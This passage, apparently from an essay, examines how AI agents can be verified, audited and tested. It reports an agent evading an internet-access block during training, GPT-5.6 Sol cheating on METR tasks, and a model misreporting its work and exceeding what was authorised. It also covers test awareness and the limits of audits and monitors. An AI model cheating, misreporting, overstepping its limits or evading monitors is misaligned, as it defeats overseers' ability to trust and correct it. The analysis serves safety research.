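Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory, but a real computer has a finite number of possible states, and in principle someone could examine them all. Model checking does this for small systems. Engineers describe a system as a set of states and the steps between them, and specify a property that should always hold. A program then visits every state the system can reach, and if one of them breaks the property, it prints the steps that led there. For the two cash machines that share an account, it would quickly report the order of events that loses a deposit, however rarely that order occurs in practice.

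Visiting each state takes less work than trying every order of events, because many orders pass through the same state. The two ten-step processes with 184,756 interleavings have only 11 × 11, or 121, positions, counting how far each process has got, and three such processes have 1,331. Fifty have about 10⁵², too many to visit, and each shared yes-or-no value can double the count. Engineers call this growth state explosion. They reduce it by skipping orders that can't affect the result, or by checking a simplified model, whose results apply to the real system only if the simplification kept everything that matters.

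This method won't work for a language-model agent, because the agent's state includes the text it has read. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of only 1,000 tokens.

### The seL4 kernel

People can also reason about all the states together, just as a page of algebra can prove a fact about every number. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) did this in *seL4* for the kernel of an operating system, the part that has unlimited access to the hardware and that every other program depends on. Their kernel has 8,700 lines in the C programming language and 600 lines of assembly code, which specifies individual processor instructions.

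They first wrote a specification of how the kernel should respond to every request. Then they used a theorem prover to show that the C code never does anything the specification doesn't allow. As long as their assumptions hold, the kernel therefore never crashes, never gets stuck in an endless loop, and can't be compromised by a malformed request. The result covers hostile programs as well as faulty ones, because they placed no limits on what the other programs on the computer might do.

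The proof runs to 200,000 lines and covers 7,500 of the kernel's lines of C, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of code. Designing and writing the kernel took a little over two person-years and the proof took about 20, though nine of those went into reusable tools and libraries. The kernel is far longer than the programs for which Parnas had seen such proofs, but still tiny compared with a search engine.

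Nobody needs to hold half a metre of proof in their head, because a computer checks it step by step and a small separate program can repeat the check. Testing and ordinary use had found 16 faults in the C code before work on its proof began in earnest, and that work found another 144. Most were slips such as typing errors, and many could crash the kernel or open a security hole.

The designers had to make the kernel easy to reason about. Klein and colleagues thought concurrent programs were much harder to prove things about than ordinary ones, so they limited their proof to a computer with a single processor and let outside events interrupt the kernel only at a few chosen points. They gave up little speed. Sending a message between programs took 224 processor cycles, compared with 206 for a similar kernel with hand-tuned code, although they had not yet verified the fast version of the message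 code. This gives some support to the view that builders will accept designs people can check, at least for a program of this size.

Verifying the kernel again after a change could take a lot of work. Local improvements to the code needed little, but one new feature that altered less than 5% of the code took about a person-year, or 17% of the original effort, because it broke facts that the rest of the proof relied on. People would have to do this kind of work repeatedly for a self-modifying system, unless software could do the proving.

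### What the proof leaves out

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* gives the current list of things that the team takes for granted. On ARM processors these include about 340 lines of assembly code, along with the roughly 1,200 lines that start the kernel up. The hardware has to work as described, and other devices must not overwrite the kernel's memory. A separate proof that secrets don't leak between programs leaves out timing, so one program might still learn something by measuring how long another takes. The team no longer has to assume that the compiler, which turns C into instructions for the processor, is correct on the processors where a tool checks its output. They see the list as a strength, because anyone who doubts the kernel can examine a few specific items instead of thousands of lines.

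James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that no such list can ever be empty. A proof can establish facts about a program as a mathematical object, but only experience can show that the physical machine running it behaves as the axioms describe. The seL4 team agrees, and gives the example of a cosmic ray that changes a value in memory. Fetzer is right, but his point applies equally to every other way of gaining confidence in a machine. For the kernel, the physical assumptions are modest and engineers have long experience with them.

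The specification can also be wrong. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that a cynic might say their proof shows only that the code has exactly the same bugs as the specification. They reply that the specification is a third as long as the code when both are written in the same notation, and much easier to think about.

A proof about a kernel can show what the programs running on it can't reach, but it doesn't show what they will do. That can be enough to protect a much larger system. Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* sets out a plan for using the kernel to gain assurance about systems of around a million lines of code. If the kernel isolates the parts of a system from one another, people need to verify only the parts on which a given property depends. The same isolation would work for an AI agent whose weights nobody understands. But it would not have stopped the agents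 of July 2026 from exchanging messages through a repository that all of them were allowed to use, because a kernel enforces whatever permissions people choose, even mistaken ones.

### Proofs that nobody has taken in whole

For decades, mathematicians have had to decide whether to believe proofs they can't follow from beginning to end. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the infinitely many possible maps to well over a thousand cases, which a computer checked. Nobody could check all the cases by hand, and some mathematicians doubted that this counted as a proof.

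Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis raised a similar doubt about software in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because colleagues have read the proof, explained it to one another, looked for holes in it and used the result in their own work, not because a formal derivation exists. They thought a proof that a program is correct didn't deserve the same confidence, because it is so long and tedious that nobody puts it through this process.

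Their account of how mathematicians come to believe things is convincing, but their conclusion about software has held up less well. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a computer-checkable proof of the four colour theorem, about 60,000 lines long by Trustworthy Systems' count. Few people will ever read those lines, but many have read the small program that checks them, and mathematicians have used it on many other proofs. The social process still takes place, but around the checker instead of each proof. People also have to read the theorem's statement and agree that it means what they think it means, which is fairly easy for the four colour theorem because the statement is short.

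In October 2026 mathematicians received far more proofs than they could read. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced from roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in less than 24 hours. A sign error had ruined the argument in one of them and affected two related ones, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, and the company revised another 14.

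Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, and worried mainly about the ones without a Lean proof. Melissa Lee of Monash University said a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. A Lean proof would address Sutherland's worry but wouldn't help Lee's colleague understand the manuscript. Knowing that a theorem is true can be enough for someone who only wants to use it, but understanding why it is true requires following an argument.

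A proof can be checked before it is well understood, as happened with the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that they can, and its *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* offered both a written proof and a Lean version. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result before they had scrutinised it further. A month later a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

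So the computer had checked one proof while mathematicians were trying to follow another. The theorem is probably true, but the mismatch shows why a certificate isn't enough reason to accept a plain-English account of what an AI system did. The certificate covers only the formal version, so someone has to check separately that the English account matches it.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want developers to provide certificates for AI systems that act in the world. They point out that even months of testing can miss serious faults. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release.

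The proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, including what its makers are unsure about. A safety specification defines, in the same terms, which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification, or at least that the probability of a violation is below some limit. For a self-driving car, the specification might be a set of ranked traffic rules, and the world model would describe roads, weather and other drivers. The car would also monitor whether its surroundings still fit the model, and switch to a simpler backup system when they don't.

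The AI system can remain as opaque as any other trained network. Dalrymple and colleagues argue in a footnote that people don't need to understand the system or even the proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and the code that does the checking can be a few hundred lines long. They are right about the proof, but people would also have to understand the specification and the world model, since a valid proof based on a false model doesn't show that the system is safe in the real world. The paper calls for world models that people can audit, which could be the largest job of all for a complicated environment.

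Errors in the world model also add up over time. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system that provably meets its specification over *n* steps will meet it in reality with a probability of at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If the error rate is 1 in 10,000 per step, the guaranteed probability that the agent stays safe is about 90% over 1,000 steps and about 37% over 10,000. That is a weak guarantee for an agent that works for weeks. The real probability may be much higher, since many errors in a model do no damage, but the certificate can't show that.

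### Can anyone specify harm?

The most common objection is that nobody can define harm precisely enough. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves give the example of a chatbot that should never give harmful advice. Whether advice harms someone depends on many facts about their life, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Engineers could instead specify something easier to measure that usually accompanies harm. But a capable system that optimises for the measure may find ways to satisfy it and still do harm, a pattern called Goodhart's law.

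They reply that most approaches to AI safety share this difficulty, because they also have to formalise what a system should aim for. They also expect AI systems to help by proposing specifications, criticising them, and finding cases in which two candidates disagree. Engineers can sometimes specify a whole system without being able to specify its parts. For example, they could define a collision in logic, even though nobody can define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera.

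The first reply is fair as a defence against rival approaches, but it doesn't make harm easier to define. Help from AI systems could be valuable, but people would still have to judge whether the resulting specification captures what they meant. The point about whole systems is the best of the three, because it suggests where certificates will work. They suit harms that consist of a definite event, such as a collision, a login without the right password, or a DNA synthesiser producing a listed pathogen, but misleading a user is not a definite event. The paper suggests starting with machines that provably can't allow such a login or produce such a pathogen.

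Other critics might say that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But the AI system may hold such a model in weights that nobody can read, and people would then be unable to audit it.

They concede that a readable and highly accurate model of human behaviour may be out of reach. Instead, they propose to allow each person a range of possible behaviours and prove that the system is safe for all of them. Klein and colleagues similarly placed no limits on the programs running on their kernel. That worked because the hardware keeps those programs out of the kernel's memory. No such barrier separates a household robot from people. If the model allows people to step in front of the robot at any moment, the robot may be provably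 harmless only if it barely moves.

### Where the proposal stood in 2026

In the two years after the paper, its three components advanced unevenly. Finding proofs, which Dalrymple and colleagues hoped AI systems would take over, has become much easier. According to Mint, OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem and another 17 to formalise and verify the solution. If proofs about programs become similarly easy to find, certificates could help with code that is written faster than people can read it. One of the paper's examples is a tool that translates a program from one language to another and proves that both versions behave alike. With such a proof, a team could accept a port like Bun's without reading half a million lines. At seL4's ratio of proof to code, the proof would run to about 14 million lines, which is far too many for people to write but perhaps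 not for machines.

Specification has advanced much less. Joseph Sifakis, who shared the 2007 Turing Award for his part in developing model checking, argues in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) that verification can prove the absence of defects in traditional systems, but that people can only test neural networks, and tests can reveal defects but never rule them out. This is slightly too strong, because researchers have proved narrow properties of small networks, including some that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. His second argument applies to networks of any size. A formula can describe a chess program's inputs and outputs, so a checker can establish whether a move is legal. But no formula connects a question about the capital of France to the answer "Paris", so somebody has to interpret both to see that the answer is right.

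Sifakis does offer a formal definition of dishonesty. An agent is dishonest if it asserts something that it knows to be false:

$$\mathit{says}(x,p)\land \mathit{knows}(x,\neg p)$$

Here *x* is the agent, *p* is a statement, and ¬*p* means that the statement is false. The definition is short and plausible, and a checker could apply it to an agent that kept its knowledge in a list. Language models don't store knowledge that way, so checking one would require a reliable way to read what it knows from its activations. Tools like the Jacobian lens read only a small part of those activations. The obstacle here is finding out what the agent knows, and further progress in interpretability would help a great deal.

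He also warns that agents that are each provably safe can still block one another when they work together, like the threads in Lee's program. A certificate for a single agent therefore doesn't cover a group of them.

### Checking steps at random

A random audit of a system's records, which the defender of inspection proposed in 2014, takes less work and needs no proof about the whole system. Cryptography can make cheating hard. The system first publishes a short code computed from its entire record, and any later change to the record would produce a different code. The auditors wait until then to choose which steps to examine, so the system can't alter only those steps.

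If auditors check a fraction *q* of the steps, chosen at random, and *k* of the steps are bad, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

Suppose auditors check a random 1% of a system's steps. If 10 steps are bad, they have about a 10% chance of finding any of them. With 69 bad steps the chance is about even, and with 300 it is about 95%. On average, the system would commit about a hundred bad steps before the auditors found one. This works well for repeated misbehavior, such as an agent regularly claiming to have run tests it never ran, because the auditors would discover it early in a long period of use. But they would have a 99% chance of missing a single disastrous step, and to have a 95% chance of catching it, they would have to check 95% of all steps.

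The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every bad step they check. If they recognise only half, the chance of catching a system that takes 300 bad steps falls from 95% to about 78%. The chance may be close to zero, however many steps they check, if the harm comes from a combination of steps that each look fine, or if the auditor is an AI system as easily fooled as those that read the Hugging Face transcripts. Rerunning a step with the same weights, inputs and random choices can confirm that the record is genuine, but not that the step was a good idea.

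The Hugging Face attack is a useful test of the proposal. A 1% sample of the agents' messages and files would have contained about 700 items, and an attentive reader would probably have needed only a handful to see that something was badly wrong. But OpenAI had underestimated earlier warnings. A random audit would have given the company more evidence, but somebody would still have had to look at it and act in time. An audit after the attack would have been too late to help Hugging Face.

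Auditors can check the riskiest steps more closely than the rest. Suppose an agent takes a million steps, and 2,000 of them send money, delete data or alter the code that monitors it. Checking all 2,000 before they take effect, along with 1% of the rest, is only about a fifth more work than checking 1% of all steps. A disastrous step would then get past the auditors mainly if they misjudged it or if it belonged to a kind they hadn't thought to list. The agents' message board at OpenAI began with a request for ideas, a kind of step that auditors probably wouldn't have listed.

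## What can testing establish?

An audit or a proof helps only with faults that someone has thought to describe. For the rest, people rely on behavioural testing, which means giving a system tasks, watching what it does, and predicting from that how it will behave later. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power worked out the limits of such predictions, in large part through arithmetic, long before anyone wanted to make them about AI agents.

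### The rule of three

If a system has run *n* times without failing, it may never fail, or it may fail rarely and the tester has been lucky. Suppose each run fails with probability *p*, whatever happens in the other runs. The chance of seeing no failures is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester wants the largest failure rate that could still plausibly give a clean record, and by convention "plausibly" means at least 5% of the time:

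$$(1-p)^n=0.05\;\;\Rightarrow\;\; n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3\;\;\Rightarrow\;\; p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p* when *p* is small. After 300 clean runs, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the system fails in less than 1% of runs. If it failed more often than that, the chance of seeing 300 clean runs would be less than 5%.

Doctors know this as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who read that an operation has no complications. If a surgeon has operated on 50 patients without complications, the true complication rate could still be nearly 6%. Regulators also expect drug companies to use the rule for side effects that did not occur in trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

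To show that an agent fails less than once in a million uses, testers need three million runs without a failure. If each run takes an hour, a thousand copies working day and night need 125 days, which a large company could afford. Judging the results at ten minutes each would take one person about 250 years of full-time work, so in practice a program or another AI system does most of the judging. If the agent fails once, the testers need about 4.7 million runs in total to make the same claim, and they mustn't change the agent in the meantime.

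A clean record is also worth less if the judge misses things. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises anyone who reads that a treatment had no side effects to ask how thoroughly the doctors looked for them. If a failure has only a probability *s* of showing up in the test record, the rule becomes

$$p\approx\frac{3}{s\,n}$$

A judge who notices half of all failures therefore needs twice as many runs. If *s* is zero, no number of runs is enough.

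### A billion hours

Safety regulators sometimes require failure rates far below one in a million uses. A catastrophic failure in a commercial aircraft must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the combined lifetimes of all aircraft of that type. Engineers usually take this to mean less than one failure per billion flight hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems that could fail this way.

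By the rule of three, testers need three billion hours of operation without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours. That would take about 340,000 years with one copy of the system and 340 years with a thousand copies. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, also concludes that such testing would take too long, based on the average wait for a failure. If a system fails once in a billion ten-hour flights, testers with one copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see it fail, and testers with 10,000 copies would wait 114 years.

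Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked instead what a clean record says about the future. For someone who knows nothing else about a system that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is 50%, and one can be 95% sure of only about the next 53 hours. Even odds of a billion more failure-free hours require a billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 115,000 years. This is a third of the figure from the rule of three because even odds are a weaker guarantee.

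Sifakis puts the standard for safety-critical tasks at about one failure in 100 million hours, and thinks systems with AI components can't currently meet it. Most agents don't need to. An agent that drafts emails can fail every week and still be worth using. But if people give an agent ten million tasks a day, a failure that happens once in a million tasks happens ten times a day. The agent's users also get through three million tasks in about seven hours, so they will learn more about its rare failures in a day than its testers did in months. Littlewood and Strigini expected this for any very reliable system. They thought its makers might achieve that reliability but wouldn't know it until people had used the system a great deal.

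### Fixing what the tests find

Testers usually repair the faults they find, so the system improves during testing. Statisticians have tried to account for this improvement by fitting a curve to the times between failures and extending it to predict later reliability. The curve tends to flatten because faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that remain are harder to find and improve reliability less when fixed. In test data from a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In some large programs, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

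Butler and Finelli extended one such curve to the level of reliability that aircraft need. The curve came from an earlier experiment in which removing six bugs from a small program cut its failures from nearly every input to fewer than one in a thousand. If the trend held, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that reliability, and finding the last one would take more than 300,000 years of running the program.

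Repairs can also introduce new faults, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule this out except to run the repaired program for a long time without trouble. They reported that for some large systems, a fix eventually becomes as likely to make things worse as better.

Another idea was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each of three versions fails once in a million inputs, and they fail independently, two of them will be wrong together only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe how John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explained that some inputs are hard to handle correctly, so if one programmer gets an input wrong, another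 is more likely to get it wrong too. For very reliable systems, testing can't show whether versions fail independently. A voting system could run in testing for a century without two versions failing together, even if shared failures were a thousand times more common than independence implies.

The same caution applies when developers have one language model check another's work, since models trained on similar data may miss the same errors.

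### What engineers add to the tests

Butler and Finelli thought engineers would have to lower their requirements or give up proving reliability by experiment, and they found neither option appealing. Littlewood and Strigini wanted to supplement testing with simple designs, new versions that change as little as possible, and safety functions kept in small, separate systems. They also thought proofs might eventually give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood programs, though in 1993 they knew of no examples. The seL4 kernel is arguably one now.

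Their most useful suggestion for AI agents is to design systems so that no program has to be extremely reliable. British nuclear inspectors at the time told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant had to have other protections. The same approach could work for an agent that makes payments. Suppose the agent attempts a bad payment once in 1,000 tasks, and a simple program with a fixed spending limit fails to stop one bad payment in 10,000. If those failures are unrelated, a bad payment gets through about once in ten million tasks, and testers have to confirm only the two higher failure rates. The agent's failures and the program's are more likely to be unrelated than those of two similar models, unless the agent looks for a way around the limit.

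Aircraft makers also use tests, but traditional engineering aims for near-complete understanding of a critical system, and this understanding makes the tests stronger evidence (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*). If engineers are 95% confident, from the way they designed and checked a system, that it has no dangerous faults, and it then runs for *n* hours without failing, it is likely to run for another 10*n*. Without that prior confidence, it has even odds of running for another *n*. The engineers can also build up the evidence in stages. Ten thousand hours without failure are enough to put a few aircraft into service for a year, and that year's record supports a larger fleet for the next.

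Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that AI systems qualify for this treatment, because nobody can explain a trained network's behaviour well enough to justify the 95%. This is a problem for anyone who wants testing to replace understanding, because the less people know about a system, the more testing they need.

A developer's record might supply some of the missing confidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a method has produced *n* systems, all of them good, and there is no other evidence, the chance that the next one will also be good is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A record of ten safe models would therefore help, but it would still leave about one chance in twelve that the eleventh is unsafe. The calculation also assumes that the new model resembles the old ones in the ways that matter, yet developers usually release a new model because it can do things the old ones couldn't.

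### How agents spoil the arithmetic

All these calculations assume that tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody could convert a reliability figure from one setting to another. Agents are used in a much wider range of settings than operating systems, because people can ask them for almost anything. Suppose 1% of the tasks that users bring are unlike any in the tests, and an agent fails on one in 100 of those but never on the rest. It will fail once in 10,000 uses, but it could pass a billion tests. An attacker can also search for the unusual inputs that make the agent fail.

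Test runs also have to be independent of one another. A company might report 3,000 clean runs that consist of 30 kinds of task in 100 slightly different wordings each. If the agent either succeeds on every wording of a task or fails on all of them, the company has effectively run 30 tests, and the rule of three lets it claim a failure rate below about 10%, rather than 0.1%. Agents that can communicate make this worse, because one agent's discovery can change what hundreds of others do, as it did before the attack on Hugging Face.

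The system also has to stay the same. Strictly, any change to an agent's model, tools or instructions restarts the count of test hours at zero, unless someone can show that the change doesn't matter. A company that replaces its model every month can test a thousand copies for a total of about 720,000 hours between replacements. If none fail, this supports a claim of less than one failure in 240,000 hours, and testing at that pace will never support a much stronger claim. An agent that rewrites its own tools while it works may never stay the same long enough to build up a test record.

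Other industries have long dealt with versions of these problems. Drug companies know that patients in a trial differ from patients in general, and car makers change their models every few years. Unlike them, developers of agents also have to worry that their product will detect that it is being tested.

### When the system recognises the test

Test awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that it had grown during a single training run, with the model's reasoning referring to being tested in 2% of cases at the start and 20.6% by the end. These figures count only written remarks, so they probably miss some cases in which the model noticed the test but didn't mention it.

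How much this matters depends on which tests the model recognises. Suppose it spots a fifth of them at random and behaves perfectly on those. Failures can then show up only in the other four-fifths, so *s* in the second formula is 0.8 and testers need only a quarter more runs. But a model is unlikely to recognise tests at random. Ordinary requests for help with a spreadsheet look the same in a test as in real life. Contrived scenarios like Anthropic's blackmail test, which testers stage to learn about the worst behaviour, are much easier to spot. For those tests *s* could be close to zero while the average over all the tests still looks reassuring.

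A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's clean record in the blackmail test depended at least partly on its noticing that the situation was staged. The model need not have been plotting, because training rewards good answers on tasks that look like tests, and a model could learn to be more careful on them without any further aim.

One way developers can respond is to build tests from real use, by taking a recorded request, removing the old model's answer and having the new model reply. This makes the request look real. The method works best for conversations. To replay an agent's work, testers also have to imitate the websites it visited, the files it changed and the people who replied to it, and the agent may notice flaws such as missing web pages. The recorded requests were also made to an older model, so they won't include the longer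 and riskier jobs that people will give its successor once they see that it can do them.

Testers can also repeat a staged scenario while suppressing the model's awareness that it is being tested, as Anthropic did, but they need access to the model's activations and a good idea of which patterns to suppress.

Finally, developers can monitor what a model does outside tests, though this catches an action only after the model has taken it. On 20 September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run got round the block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

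### A score with three values

A model can also distort a test without hiding anything, by scoring points in ways the testers didn't intend. The clearest example concerns METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a skilled person takes. METR estimates it by giving a model tasks of many lengths and fitting a curve to its successes and failures.

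In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the model cheated on some of the tasks. The result depended almost entirely on how the testers counted these attempts, as METR (2026) reported:

| How the testers treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
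| As success | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR didn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compared the result to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds when someone is barefoot and over 3,000 when they wear boots.

Each way of counting makes an assumption that nobody can check from the scores. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, when it may have been able to and taken a shortcut anyway. Counting it as a success credits the model with work that it may not be able to do. When METR left the attempts out, it had no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the interval was 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. The test suite already had few such tasks. According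 to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 are designed to take 16 hours or more.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the general trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That is a sensible way to proceed when a measurement fails, but it relies on experts' judgement in place of the test result.

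The episode fits a warning from the engineers Littlewood and Strigini, whose *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) looks back at their own earlier paper. They noted that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but that doubt had shifted to things such as the software that runs a test and the "oracle" that decides whether an answer is right. They were thinking of oracles with mistakes in them. An agent under test might also look for those mistakes, as the Hugging Face attackers did when they tried to deceive a judge that didn't exist. A longer test doesn't help, because it gives the agent more time to look.

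METR did establish that GPT-5.6 Sol will cheat. This matters to anyone who gives the model work that nobody checks, perhaps more than the number of hours does. Investigators used the same model that summer to read the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack.

### The model that OpenAI held back

Testing sometimes catches problems before a model is released. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as a model that could handle complex tasks with less human help. At the end of September it shelved the release because its internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). The model sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, and went beyond the work people had authorised without asking them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that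 it "didn't quite meet the bar" on those two points.

Common faults are easy to find by testing, unlike rare ones. A model that oversteps its instructions once in 100 tasks has a 95% chance of doing so at least once in 300 tests, and a company can run 300 tests in an afternoon. OpenAI was also comparing two models, which avoids some of the difficulties with absolute figures. A large difference between two models on the same tests needs explaining even if the tests don't closely resemble real use. If anything, test awareness makes the bad result more convincing. A newer model that recognises tests better and behaves well when it does should look safer than its predecessor, so if it looks worse, it probably is worse.

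Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that Jain told the *Wall Street Journal* the model did worse on two safety evaluations, but that the newspaper's report didn't name them. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell how large the difference was or how many tests it was based on. The decision also came after a summer of incidents, and a company under less scrutiny might have interpreted the same results more favorably.

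The comparison also provides little evidence about the safety of the earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. A rule that each model must be at least as safe as the last protects people only if the last one was safe enough. Astra was already on sale when OpenAI held back its successor, and the UK's AI Security Institute had found Astra more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

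Jain also said that GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to "laziness", or giving up on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. The two may be hard to separate, because a persistent agent will sometimes keep going when it should have stopped to ask. If so, a test that measures only completed tasks would have counted some unauthorised behaviour as an improvement.

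### Failed tests and passed tests

One failed safety test is enough to show that a system can do what the testers feared, but it doesn't show how often this will happen or why. It may also be weaker evidence than it seems, because the testers may have marked a harmless action as harmful, or the model may have responded to the scenario as a game. But a failure gives testers a specific behaviour to investigate, which a pass does not. They can rerun the test, change one detail at a time, read the chain of thought and find out whether the behaviour persists in a more realistic setting.

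Passing a test supports an upper limit on how often this version of the system fails in similar conditions, as long as the judge would have noticed failures and the system did not behave better than usual because it was being tested. Such a limit can be very useful for common failures and ordinary tasks. It gives almost no information about a failure that happens once in a million tasks unless someone has run millions of tests.

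In tests of ability, success is stronger evidence than failure. A model that writes a working attack on a piece of software has shown that it can, provided it didn't cheat. A model that fails may lack the ability, but it may also have held back, or the testers may not have found the right instructions or tools. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but concludes that none of them reached the company's "High" threshold for improving AI systems. The conclusion about self-improvement can be wrong without anyone noticing, because it depends on what the testers were unable to get the models to do.

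A pass is even weaker evidence if it follows a failure on the same test. Suppose OpenAI trains GPT-6.1 Astra further until it does well on the two evaluations it did badly on. The model may have learned to stay within its instructions, or it may have learned only how to behave in situations like those two evaluations, and the scores would look the same. Testers can tell the difference only with tests that weren't used in the training, and once they use the results of those tests to guide more training, they need new ones.

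## Do the reasons for trusting people apply to AI agents?

An employer also learns only a limited amount from an applicant's good interview. The applicant knows it is a test, behaves better than usual during it, and will later face situations the interviewer never thought of. Employers hire people anyway, and it usually turns out well enough. So it seems fair to ask why an AI agent that has passed far more tests than any applicant should have to meet a higher standard.

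### The case for equal treatment

Nobody can trace how a judge's brain arrives at a prison sentence, and patients don't ask how a surgeon's brain works before an operation. People can explain their actions, but their explanations are often wrong. In an experiment by the psychologist Petter Johansson and his colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The researchers then secretly swapped the photographs and asked participants to explain their choice. Most didn't notice the swap and sincerely gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

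Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, conclude from such evidence that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. They think people should have a right to an explanation of an automated decision, but one like a good official would give, with a few sentences on the factor that mattered most. If regulators insist on seeing a system's inner workings, they may require simpler and less accurate systems in fields such as medicine, where better decisions would do the most good. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports a related proposal by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues that people worry less about human decisions because they mistakenly believe they understand them.

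The case is even stronger for agents than for the simple decision tools Zerilli and colleagues had in mind. Testers can rerun an agent and look inside it while it works, which no employer can do with an applicant. Before a company sells an agent, its testers may have watched it do more work than a person does in a career.

### Familiar and unfamiliar minds

Hill argues in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that even if AI systems are as transparent as people, that doesn't make them equally acceptable. Human brains evolved slowly, in similar surroundings, and work in much the same way from one person to the next. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and have different goals. A prejudiced manager discriminates in ways that other people have learned to look for, but an AI system might invent new ways to discriminate and new ways to hide it. In his most extreme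 example, an AI system might turn the universe into paper clips as a strange way of carrying out its instructions, which no human being would decide to do.

Hill's argument therefore depends on how stable, uniform and safe the hidden processes are. He accepts that the case for a higher standard might disappear if there were only one kind of opaque AI, and people had observed it for a long time and found it as predictable as a human being. This seems the right way to frame the question, though he is generous to people when he calls their hidden processes safe, since human motives have led to massacres. But people do know a lot about greed, jealousy and fear, and have built laws and institutions to deal with them.

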